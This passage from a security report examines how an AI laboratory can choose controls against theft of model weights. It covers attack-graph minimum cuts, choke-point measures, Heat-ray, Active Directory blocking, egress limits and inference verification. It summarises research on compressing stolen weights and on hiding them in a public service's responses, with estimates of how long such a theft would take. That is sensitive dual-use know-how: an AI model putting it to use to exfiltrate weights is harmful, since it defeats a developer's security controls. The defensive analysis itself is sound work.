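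The defender has to remove the causes, either by disabling two file-transfer connections to machine 2 or by disabling three connections from machine 0. The first option disables fewer connections but costs more. The administrator can carry it out only by shutting down file transfer on machine 2 for everyone, which costs 20 in the example, while blocking all traffic from machine 0 disables the three connections together for 10.

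The restriction to initial conditions still allows controls deep inside a laboratory. A security team can't guarantee that a thief will never hold an administrator role, but it can decide whether one employee alone may grant the role. That setting is an initial condition because it exists before the attack begins, even if the thief encounters it late. Such a control is hard to bypass if it applies to every request, however the requester got in.

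### Actions with joint costs

Earlier work had treated each fix as independent of the others, which Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, called inappropriate for real environments. Patching many systems, for example, may cost nearly the same as patching one. Their later patent assigns a cost to each strategy, meaning a set of actions that together protect the target, and sets three rules:

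- Doing nothing costs nothing.
- If one strategy disables every condition that another does, it costs at least as much.
- Two strategies together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs.

Two-person approval costs 4, which is consistent with these rules because it lies between the cost of the more expensive asset (3) and the cost of both bought separately (5). The second rule is doubtful, however, because a broad measure can easily cost less than a narrow one. The patent's own example breaks the rule. Stopping the login service on machine 1 costs 15 and disables one connection, while blocking machine 0 costs 10 and disables that connection and two others. The rule makes sense only if the cost is that of the cheapest way to disable at least the conditions in question.

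The patent's algorithm works forward from the initial conditions and keeps the k lowest-cost strategies at each point. The defender can block an exploit by disabling any one of its conditions, so the algorithm treats the strategies for all those conditions as alternatives. To deny the attacker an intermediate condition, the defender has to block every exploit that produces it, so the algorithm combines one strategy for each exploit.

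A small k saves time but may discard a shared control too early. In another of the patent's examples, the defender must block two exploits. Action 1 blocks the first exploit for 10, action 3 blocks the second for 10, and action 2 blocks both for 18. With k = 1, the algorithm keeps only the cheapest action for each exploit and reaches a total of 20. With k = 2, it also keeps action 2 and finds the better total of 18. In the example laboratory, the algorithm with k = 1 would likewise keep the separate controls on the identity system and the signing key, discard approval, and reach a total of 5.

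According to Albanese and colleagues, the running time grows almost in proportion to graph size for some values of k, but the patent gives no graph sizes. The worst possible error with k = 1 increases with the depth of the graph and the number of connections into a point, though they say the error is much smaller in practice.

### Weighing cost against remaining damage

Dewri and colleagues considered a team that can't afford to close every path. They scored each set of controls on its cost and on "residual damage", the harm that an attacker could still do. Their test network had four machines and 19 possible controls, which can be combined into 524,288 different sets.

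The simplest approach is to weight each score and add the results. Dewri and colleagues found that equal weights didn't produce a balanced solution and that the answer was quite sensitive to the weights. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most promising sets of controls. It looks for sets where improving one score would mean worsening the other. A manager can see from the resulting list how much damage each increase in spending would prevent.

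Some of these sets depended heavily on a single control. Dewri and colleagues therefore searched again for sets whose residual damage would not rise if any one control failed. Of the best sets from the earlier search, only the one with no controls qualified. The new sets ranged from that one, which cost nothing and left a damage score of 58.8, to one that cost 26 and left no damage. The researchers preferred a set that cost 12 and left a damage score of 13.5.

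A genetic algorithm gives no proof that the sets it finds are the best. Five runs from different starting points gave the same results, which is encouraging, but a computer could check all half a million sets one by one. Dewri and colleagues also assume that the costs of separate controls are independent, and admit that this may be unrealistic. For example, if two controls need the same new software, their model counts its cost twice. Saha (2016) later developed algorithms with proven limits on the error for their type of attack graph, and evaluated them on real and synthetic graphs.

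### Exact answers for large graphs

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many large problems are much easier to solve. In *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems*, Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019) found minimum cuts in AND/OR graphs using satisfiability software, which checks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They looked for the set of components that an attacker could disable with the least total effort to stop an industrial plant. The mathematics is the same for a defender who wants to stop a theft.

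In a version of their small example adapted to weight theft, a thief needs a decryption key and either of two administrator roles. Protecting the key costs 5 and protecting each role costs 2, so the cheapest defense is to protect both roles for 4. Treating the key and the two roles as three alternative routes in a max-flow calculation would lead to protecting all three for 9.

The method has four steps, given here for a theft:

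1. Work backward from the goal and write a formula for everything the thief needs. In the example, this is "key and (role 1 or role 2)".
2. Negate the formula, so that it is true exactly when the theft fails.
3. Convert it into a list of short clauses, all of which must be true. A standard conversion adds extra variables to keep the list from growing too fast.
4. Attach a penalty to each condition, equal to the cost of blocking it, and have the software find the solution with the lowest total penalty.

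Barrère and colleagues use a method that finds an exact minimum, unlike the greedy algorithm. On a 2014 laptop, it solved graphs of 10,000 points in about 3 seconds on average and graphs of 20,000 points in about 15. But they generated the test graphs at random, apparently by attaching each new point to an existing one. If so, few components would feed into more than one part of the graph, which makes a graph easier to solve. The graph of a laboratory where many systems depend on the same identity system could take longer.

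The same kind of software can handle two-person approval if the analyst attaches the penalties to controls instead of conditions. For the example laboratory, let each name below equal 1 if the team buys that control and 0 if it does not. Every path needs at least one control:

- laptop + identity system + approval + weights server + outbound link ≥ 1
- vendor account + identity system + approval + weights server + outbound link ≥ 1
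- build system + signing key + approval + weights server + outbound link ≥ 1

The fourth path needs no line of its own, because anything that satisfies the third line also closes the fourth path. The software then finds the lowest-cost choice that satisfies all three lines, which is approval alone, for 4. The team can confirm this by hand, because with less than 4 to spend it could buy only the vendor account, the signing key or the identity system, and each leaves at least one path open.

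## Choke points found by counting shared paths

A minimum-cut calculation requires a cost for every control. Many security teams use a simpler method. They count the attack paths through each asset and secure the ones with the highest counts first. The counts are quick to produce and easy to explain, but securing those assets may still leave a path open.

### Path share, betweenness and dominators

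Path share is the fraction of listed attack paths that pass through a given asset. In the example laboratory, the vendor account is on one of the four paths, so its path share is 25 percent. An analyst can calculate path share without listing every path. If the graph has no loops, the number of paths through an asset is the number of routes from the start to it times the number of routes from it to the goal. A thief can reach the signing key in two ways, with or without the laptop, and has one way onward, so two paths pass through the key.

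Betweenness is a measure from the study of social networks. It covers every pair of points in the graph and counts only the shortest routes between them:

betweenness(v) = sum of σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t), for every s and t other than v with a route from s to t

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v.

A dominator is an asset on every path from the start to the goal, so it has a path share of 100 percent and is a cut by itself.

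The three measures give different pictures of the laboratory. The betweenness figures cover routes among the seven assets only.

| Asset | Path share | Betweenness | Dominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50% | 0 | No |
| Vendor account | 25% | 0 | No |
| Build system | 50% | 1 | No |
| Identity system | 50% | 4 | No |
| Signing key | 50% | 2 | No |
| Weights server | 100% | 5 | Yes |
| Outbound link | 100% | 0 | Yes |

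The outbound link has a betweenness of 0 because every route that reaches it ends there. An analyst can correct this by adding a finish point beyond the link. Betweenness also counts only the shortest routes, which is harder to correct. The shortest route from the laptop to the weights server goes through the identity system, so the longer route through the build system isn't counted, even though a thief who finds the identity system closed will take it.

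### A high path share does not make a cut

Four of the laboratory's assets each have a path share of 50 percent. The shares of any two add up to 100 percent, but only two of the six possible pairs are cuts.

The laptop and the identity system are each on two paths, but they share one, so securing both closes only three of the four. A thief can still go through the build system and use the signing key. The identity system and the signing key share no path, so securing both closes all four. The build system and the signing key are the worst pair because they are on the same two paths, so securing both closes only those two.

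The shares of a cut's members must add up to at least 100 percent, because every path includes at least one member. Path shares can therefore rule out a set of controls but not confirm one. For example, the shares of the vendor account and the signing key add up to 75 percent, so the two can't be a cut. Recounting the open paths after each purchase, as the greedy algorithm does, avoids counting the same path twice. Once the team has secured the identity system, the laptop is on one of the two remaining paths and the signing key is on both.

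Companies that sell attack-mapping software also promote choke points. According to XM Cyber's *Still fixing exposures one by one?*, fixing an exposure at a choke point makes many other exposures irrelevant, though this is a vendor's claim about its own method. The number of choke points depends on how many paths have to meet at an asset for it to count. Six of the laboratory's seven assets qualify if two paths are enough, but only two qualify if all four have to meet.

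### MITRE's choke-point score

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Defending against all of them is not practical, according to MITRE's *Top ATT&CK Techniques*. In May 2022, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Microsoft and other companies released a method for ranking the techniques (Thropp, 2022, *Microsoft Industry Partners Unveil Criterion for Mitre ATT&CK Prioritization*). The ranking combines scores for how often attackers use a technique, how many defenses exist against it, and whether it is a choke point.

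The method's documentation, *Top Attack Technique Methodology*, defines a choke point as a technique on which many others converge or from which many diverge. The MITRE team read public reports of attacks and counted the techniques that came before and after each one. *Understanding the Spreadsheet*, a guide to the accompanying calculator, specifies that the counts cover the techniques immediately before and after. The team gave most techniques a starting count of one before and one after. The exceptions were techniques for preparing an attack, which started with none before, and techniques for causing the final damage, which started with none after. Process Injection, in which an attacker runs code inside another program, has many techniques before and after it, while defacing a website has one before and none after.

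The score is a weighted sum:

choke-point score = w(before) × u(before) + w(after) × u(after)

The function u converts a count into a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 below a lower cutoff, rises linearly between the cutoffs, and is 1 above the upper one. The two weights add up to 1, and the user can decide how many techniques after are worth one before.

An analyst can learn little from a technique's neighbors about whether an attacker can avoid it. Suppose the analyst scores the example laboratory's assets in the same way, with equal weights and cutoffs of 0 and 2. The identity system has two assets before it and one after, so it scores 0.75. The signing key has one before and one after, so it scores 0.5, the same as the laptop. The outbound link is on every path, but it has one asset before it and none after, so it scores 0.25 and ties with the vendor account for last place.

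The documentation calls the choke-point counts "highly subjective" and recommends an attack graph as a future improvement, which Microsoft also lists as future work. The evidence behind the rankings comes from ordinary cybercrime. The project's list of the top ten ransomware techniques, for example, draws on 22 ransomware attacks. The frequency scores use 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021.

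The score for available defenses could also mislead a laboratory worried about state-backed thieves. It lowers the rank of rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, because the team found no detections or mitigations for them in the collections it searched. A skilled thief might choose a rootkit for that reason. RAND drew on ATT&CK to compile its own list of attack vectors but organized the list differently because it was focused on weight theft.

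### Heat-ray and the identity snowball attack

Counting whole routes has worked better than counting neighbors on data from a real organization. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied what they called identity snowball attacks, which spread from machine to machine through the accounts of logged-in users, as in the earlier shared-server example. The Microsoft researchers had 8.5 days of records from an organization with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. Their attack graph had about 352,000 points and 4.5 million connections.

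Dunagan and colleagues favored the defender by assuming that each login happened only once and left usable credentials only for a moment. An attacker who started from a typical machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

Heat-ray has no single target to protect. Instead of a minimum cut between a start and a goal, it looks for a sparsest cut, a small set of connections whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. The aim is to make this ratio as small as possible:

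cost of the removed connections / number of machine pairs they separate

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates it. It samples up to 1,000 starting points, finds the shortest routes to and from each, and counts how many of these routes use each connection. This count is a form of betweenness for connections instead of points. Heat-ray then proposes changes that would remove important connections, such as taking administrator rights away from a group with thousands of members.

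Removing a connection has a cost if people need it for their work, but nobody could enter a cost for each of several million connections. Heat-ray starts by giving every connection the same cost. An administrator accepts or rejects some of the proposed removals, and Heat-ray uses those decisions to estimate new costs before the next round.

The researchers ran ten rounds, judging the proposals by guidelines based on their work with the organization's administrators. They accepted fewer than a quarter of the 9,000 proposals, and the whole exercise took less than three hours. To measure the effect, they sampled 1,000 machines and calculated how many could each be used to attack more than 1,000 others. That number fell from 981 to 453 after the first round, in which they accepted 78 changes, and to 41 after all ten, a 96 percent reduction overall.

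Dunagan and colleagues also tested simpler rules that made the same number of proposals. One ranked security groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they administered. Another ranked accounts by the number of machines they logged in to multiplied by the number they administered. Like MITRE's score, both rules use only the connections into and out of a point.

| Method | Machines, out of 1,000, that could start a large attack |
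|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Ranking accounts | More than 776 |
| Ranking security groups | More than 503 |
| Both rankings together | More than 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

This is good evidence that route counts find better connections to remove than neighbor counts do, although it comes from a single organization. The 96 percent figure is a calculation on the recorded graph, not an observed fall in attacks, and it doesn't measure the risk to a particular server. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) notes that splitting a network protects its most powerful account only if the attacker starts in a different part. A thief who wants model weights needs only one route from one of the 41 remaining machines to the weights server.

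### Which connections to block in Active Directory

Later researchers did choose a single target, Domain Admin. This is the most powerful account in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access on Windows networks. BloodHound, a tool inspired by the Heat-ray paper, finds the shortest path from an ordinary account to Domain Admin. Attackers and defenders both use the tool.

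In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) asked which connections a defender with a limited budget should block. In their small example, three entry accounts all lead to the same middle point, and two equally short routes lead from there to Domain Admin. The defender can block two connections, but not the last one on either route.

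A greedy defender blocks the connection that most reduces the attacker's average chance of success, then repeats. Blocking only one of the two routes from the middle point achieves nothing, because the attacker uses the other, so the greedy defender blocks two of the three entry accounts and leaves the third open. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the attacker's average chance of success is still about 29 percent. Blocking both routes from the middle point instead would reduce it to zero.

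Path share gives the right answer in this example. Each of the two connections out of the middle point is on three of the six paths, while each entry connection is on two. The greedy method fails because it measures the attacker's best remaining path and ignores how many others are left.

In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) tested larger networks in which the attacker chooses the path most likely to succeed. They compared greedily chosen blocks with the best possible set. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials.

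| Network | Greedy, 5 blocks | Best, 5 blocks | Greedy, 10 blocks | Best, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 computers | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 4,000 computers | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Network from a second generator | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |

In two of the three networks, the last five of the ten blocks chosen by the greedy method had no effect on the average. The best set of ten did far better because some blocks help only when combined with others, as with the identity system and the signing key in the example laboratory.

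Guo and colleagues also used the minimum cut to narrow their search in one experiment on the third network. They limited the search to about 15 connections, starting with those in the minimum cut and adding others close to Domain Admin if there was room. This search found the best defense in nine of ten trials.

All of these networks are synthetic, because organizations treat their real Active Directory graphs as sensitive. Guo and colleagues also chose the failure rates, 20 percent for one type of connection and 5 percent for the others. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the resulting percentages, which don't describe the risk to any real company.

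Guo and colleagues showed that the greedy method is optimal when the network is a tree, with only one route onward from each point. On a network that was nearly a tree, the method matched the best answer in all ten trials. When they added alternative routes, it failed to do so in four out of ten. A laboratory with many exceptions to its normal access rules is probably closer to the second case.

Goel and colleagues made the attacker more adaptable in *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022). Each attempted step can succeed, fail or alert the defender. An alert ends the attack, but after a failure the attacker can try another connection. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses the same three outcomes. Under these rules, an attacker might prefer a longer path with less monitoring,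 which a count of shortest paths would not include.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) objects that this line of work, including Heat-ray, assumes the network never changes. In one of its examples, the connections of an attack path appear at different times, so a snapshot from the wrong moment misses the path. The objection is weaker against Heat-ray, which combined all the logins from its 8.5 days of data and treated each as permanent. This may include paths that no longer exist, but it doesn't miss a path just because its logins happened on different days.

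### Sorting RAND's attack vectors

RAND's list of attack vectors doesn't include paths to count, but an analyst can ask which gates each kind of attack would have to pass in a particular laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has four gates: the identity system, the signing key, the outbound link and a physical exit where guards check for storage devices.

The table below groups techniques of the kinds RAND considered by how the attack begins. The answers are illustrative and are not RAND's.

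| How the attack begins | Gate inside | Way out | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins | Identity system | Outbound link | The login can't already read the weights |
| Flaws in ordinary software | Identity system | Outbound link | The flaw is on a laptop, not on the weights server |
| Flaws in the login system | Identity system | Outbound link | The thief still needs the identity system to grant access |
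| Forgotten copies of the weights | None | Outbound link | The copy is behind the same link |
| Tampered outside code | Signing key | Outbound link | The code can't run without the laboratory's signature |
| Bribed or planted employees | Identity system | Outbound link or physical exit | Their jobs don't already give them access to the weights |
| Break-ins | None | Physical exit | The intruder carries the storage devices out |
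| Eavesdropping on equipment | None | None | The thief picks up signals from outside the building |
| Imitation through the public service | None | None | The thief trains another model on the answers |

The identity system covers four of the nine groups, and the signing key covers one more, for a total of five. The outbound link and the physical exit together cover seven. The other two groups avoid all four gates. One of them, imitation, doesn't give the thief the actual weights, but RAND included it in its study.

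Counting shared paths shows only where a control would matter if it worked. A thief who exploits a flaw in the login system still has to deal with the identity system, but may defeat the control that the laboratory was relying on.

The number of groups the inner gates cover depends heavily on the assumptions in the last column. If the bribed employee can already read the weights, and the software flaw is on the weights server, the identity system covers only two groups instead of four, while the two exits still cover seven. This favors controls at the exits, provided the laboratory has found every exit and can make the controls work.

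The counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides the list. If stolen logins are split into two entries, one for phishing and one for password cracking, the identity system covers five groups out of ten instead of four out of nine. Its share rises from 44 to 50 percent, although nothing in the laboratory has changed. Counting all 38 of RAND's vectors separately would produce another figure and give a military takeover the same weight as a phishing email.

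Path counts also depend on how the analyst draws the graph. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, compared 70 kinds of attack graph and found that a point may represent a machine, an exploit or a condition, among other things. In the example laboratory, drawing ten vendor accounts separately instead of as one asset raises the number of paths from 4 to 13. The identity system's share of paths rises from 50 to 85 percent, and the signing key's falls to 15 percent. This makes the key look unimportant, but the key and the identity system together are still the minimum cut, at a cost of 5.

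Merging attacks that face different gates into one entry can hide an open path. For example, "flaws in ordinary software" covers both a flaw on a laptop and one on the weights server, but only a thief who uses the laptop flaw has to pass through the identity system. An analyst should keep dividing such entries until every attack within an entry faces the same gates, and then check that the chosen controls cover each entry, however small its share. Dividing an entry further does no harm to the cut, since every part still has to pass the same gates.

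## Egress limits as a cut measured in bits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. The example laboratory would put one on its outbound link. Most security controls are meant to stop a thief from gaining access, whereas an egress limit is meant to slow the last step, exfiltration, when the thief can already read the weights.

An egress limit suits model weights because they are so large. A stolen email archive could get through almost any usable limit in minutes. If, for illustration, the example laboratory's weights take up 2 terabytes and its link can send 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who takes over the whole link needs 200 days to copy the weights out, whether the thief came in through the vendor account or the build system.

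The limit on the outbound link applies even if the team doesn't know how the thief got in. A thief who uses an unknown flaw in the weights server to avoid the identity system and the signing key still faces that limit. As Karvonen (2024) notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights in a data center can leave only physically or through the internet connection. If nobody can carry them out, every route must pass through the connection, including routes missing from the attack graph. Covering those routes may justify choosing the outbound link, at a cost of 6, over the identity system and the signing key, at 5.

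In the earlier calculations, an asset's capacity was its cost and the flow was only a device for a proof. With egress limits, the capacity is a real data rate and the flow is the stolen data. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most data that can leave in a day equals the smallest total capacity of any set of connections that separates the weights from the outside world. Therefore:

shortest possible theft = size of the weights / capacity of the minimum cut

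Limits on parallel links add up, because a thief can use all the links at once. If the laboratory has forgotten a maintenance line that carries one gigabit per second, a thief can copy the same 2 terabytes out in under five hours. When two limits apply to the same route, the lower one determines the maximum rate.

### From a proposal to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt argued for egress limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) by comparing a model's size with the total amount of data it has to send out during its working life. He reasoned that a developer expecting to run its best model on vastly more text than it had trained the model on would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected the amount of text processed in use to be at most 100 times the amount used in training, and perhaps less than the training amount.

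Whether a laboratory can cap a model's lifetime output below the size of its weights depends partly on how much text the model sends to users. A common rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's numbers, usually stored in 16 bits). For a rough estimate, suppose the model sends users as many tokens as it was trained on. At about 17 bits per token, the output would be some 330 bits per parameter, or roughly 20 times the size of the model. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a laboratory could compress the output to 0.1 bits per token. The total would then be 2 bits per parameter, an eighth of the model's size, so the laboratory could set such a cap. With ten times as much use, even the compressed output would be slightly larger than the model.

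The defender benefits because most of the tokens a model processes are input, which doesn't have to leave the data center. Recent models also write long reasoning that users never see. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimated that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 probably did more computing for each token sent to users than the original GPT-4 did. But the argument applies best to a laboratory's most capable model, because developers often build cheaper models to produce far more text relative to their size.

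Greenblatt gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break the data center's physical security, and a 60 percent chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defense. He said that he was not a security expert and that the answer depended on usage figures that only the laboratories have.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reported that the company had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly finish before being caught, which implies that they were not yet that low. The announcement gave no rate. In its longer report on the same measures, Anthropic reserved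 the right to change them or turn them off, so these documents are evidence only of its practice in 2025.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, proposes stricter egress limits for RAND's highest security level. The laboratory's network would have no outside connections. Within it, the weights would sit in weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network that run only signed code and hold only the weights and the systems that must read them. Hardware would limit the rate at which data could leave each enclave, even to the rest of the laboratory's network. This limit is meant to hold if every other measure against exfiltration fails.

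In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues leave the right threshold for this limit as an open question, to be settled by the size of the model and the expected attacker. They also state that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. A laboratory that can't meet this condition needs other controls.

To keep output small, they suggest discarding hidden reasoning before results leave the enclave, or moving systems that need a lot of data inside it. But each system moved inside puts more software within reach of the weights, and the draft calls for as little software there as possible.

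### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the length of a theft through a public AI service. They assume that the attacker already controls the server and can read the weights, but has to smuggle them out inside ordinary responses to accounts that the attacker also controls. The formula is:

days = (model size × compression ratio) / (bits per user per day × accounts × usable fraction)

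The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. The usable fraction is the share of the output that can carry stolen data without looking wrong.

Brown and colleagues' inputs describe a model similar to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters (3.6 terabytes), and a service with 100 million daily users. They assume that the attacker could run at most 200,000 accounts and use at most 10 percent of the output. In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages a day. The other cases add one image, then half an hour of speech, then half an hour of video. The times below follow from the formula and these inputs.

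| What users receive | Bits per user per day | Full-size model | Model compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, speech and video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day shortens the theft by a factor of 51, which is more than compression does.

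A longer theft also gives the defender more chances to notice. If the daily probability of detection is p, the thief stays undetected for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent. At that rate, the text-only thief, who needs 6,000 days, has a 0.2 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 83 percent for a theft that takes 188 days.

The second result depends heavily on p. If p is 1 percent a day, the chance of success over 188 days falls to 15 percent. Better detection does little against the 3.7-day theft, which would still succeed 96 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues assume p stays the same however active the attacker is, which they acknowledge is a limitation. In practice, 200,000 fake accounts would probably attract more attention than 200, but with 200 accounts the theft would take a thousand times as long.

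The egress limit accounts for little of the 6,000 days. With 100 million users, the service sends about 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly the size of the model. A limit just high enough for that traffic would let a thief who controlled all of it remove the full model in 1.2 days. The estimate is 5,000 times longer because it assumes that the thief controls only 0.2 percent of the users and can use only a tenth of what they receive. Both assumptions are guesses about what the defender would notice, and a cap on total traffic doesn't enforce either.

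### How small the weights can get

The compression ratio of 1/32 is also an assumption. It would leave half a bit per parameter, which is less than Brown and colleagues tested on either model whose abilities they measured.

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, often to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress the weights more, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues grouped similar pieces of the weights together, stored one typical piece for each group, and then retrained the compressed model. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which models with random weights scored 26 to 27 percent.

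| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The smaller model was almost intact after 14-fold compression, which the researchers describe as 16-fold. At 28-fold, it lost about a quarter of its advantage over random weights. The larger model lost half of its advantage at only 11-fold compression. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

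Some evidence suggests that they may be easier. Brown and colleagues also compressed Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. The restored numbers stayed close to the originals. The researchers lacked the resources to test what the restored model could do, so this result doesn't establish that a thief would get a useful copy. Brown and Mazeika's earlier version of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only "up to 16×".

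A defender should still plan for substantial compression. With the measured 14-fold reduction instead of the assumed 32-fold, the text-only theft would take about 430 days, and the thief would have a 65 percent chance of finishing undetected. Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days and the chance would be 0.2 percent.

Compression is hard to prevent by changing the weights. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to be less compressible, the compressed copy became only 3 to 10 percent larger, which would add at most 19 days to the 188 days. They also tried an idea Greenblatt had mentioned, in which the server keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model appeared much harder. The researchers preferred a hidden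 watermark that records when and where a copy was taken. It survived ordinary retraining, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and it can help only after the theft.

### Sending less

A laboratory can set a lower egress limit if its legitimate output is smaller. The largest reduction comes from producing images, speech and video on servers that don't hold the weights. In the case with video, the service's total output would be about 115 petabytes a day, some 32,000 times the size of the model. Under a limit high enough to allow that output, an attacker could send out the weights in three seconds. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the systems that produce these media on separate servers, so that only the language model's output has to leave the server that holds the weights.

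Greenblatt also proposed compressing the text. A weaker model, whose loss the laboratory could accept, runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts what the strong model will write. The strong model's server sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, so it sends less data when the weaker model is right more often.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this approach works. Using an ordinary small language model to predict the text, they compressed chat responses to 18 percent of their original size without losing a word. Versions of the small model trained for particular subjects reduced this to 9 percent, or about 1.5 bits per token, which is 15 times the 0.1 bits Greenblatt hoped for. When they let the strong model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, the result was 3.4 to 3.9 percent of the original size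 on competition mathematics problems.

In their most extreme method, the strong model sends only ten yes-or-no answers instead of text. A small model drafts an answer, asks the strong model ten questions about it, and revises the draft using the replies. The replies take up ten bits, between 0.06 and 0.37 percent of a full response. With this method, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the strong model could solve on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

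Much of that improvement didn't come from the strong model. When the small model answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent of the problems on one school mathematics test, compared with 23 percent with the strong model's help. On an algebra test, it did slightly better alone. The strong model also had the correct answer in front of it when it replied, which it wouldn't have in real use. Ten bits may therefore be enough to prompt a second look at a well-defined problem, but Rinberg and colleagues didn't test the method on advice or open-ended writing.

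The next table applies these ratios to the text-only service with 100 million users. It gives the time a thief would need if they controlled everything that crossed the boundary, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about fake accounts or hidden data. The calculation is illustrative and uses 0.1 percent for the yes-or-no method.

| How the output crosses the boundary | Output per day | Full-size model | Model compressed to 1/32 |
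|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 TB | 1.2 days | 54 minutes |
| Compressed without loss | 125 GB | 29 days | 22 hours |
| Shortest rewrite | 47 GB | 77 days | 2.4 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1.4 GB | 2,600 days | 81 days |

At this scale of public use, lossless compression of the text protects a heavily compressed model for less than a day. Of the four methods, only limiting answers to yes or no would delay the thief for months, and it would make the service worse. A laboratory with fewer users or a larger model would be better protected, because the time needed to steal the model is proportional to its size and inversely proportional to the traffic.

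### Checking what leaves

The other approach is to reduce the share of the output that a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's response is almost completely determined by the prompt, the weights and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. A second, trusted server can therefore rerun a random sample of past responses and check whether the original server really produced them.

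The match is never perfect, because small rounding differences between computers sometimes change a token. This happened at about 2 percent of positions in the experiments. The verifier has to accept any token that such a difference could explain, and a thief can hide information only in the choice among accepted tokens. If k tokens are acceptable at a position, the choice can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when k is 1. If two positions in a hundred have two acceptable tokens each, a hundred tokens can carry at most 2 bits, compared with about 1,660 without verification.

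The researchers tested four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they limited the usable information to less than 0.5 percent, which slows a thief down at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The researchers give the false-alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms people would have to review.

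If the usable fraction in Brown and colleagues' formula fell from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, the 188-day theft would take 3,750 days. This estimate is rough because it combines work from two groups that measure the fraction differently, and it applies only to text.

Verification lets a laboratory measure one of the values guessed earlier, but it depends on further conditions. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the verifying server or the logs, can't predict which responses will be checked, and can't send signals in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. An attacker who chooses the prompts might also find some that allow more variation in the responses. The verifying server also has to run the model, so the laboratory has one more copy of the weights to protect.

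### Routes around the limit

An egress limit protects only the copies behind it. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. If the engineer's laptop in the example holds a copy, the thief can send it out over the laptop's own connection without touching the weights server. The limit on the outbound link is a cut only after the laboratory has found and removed such copies.

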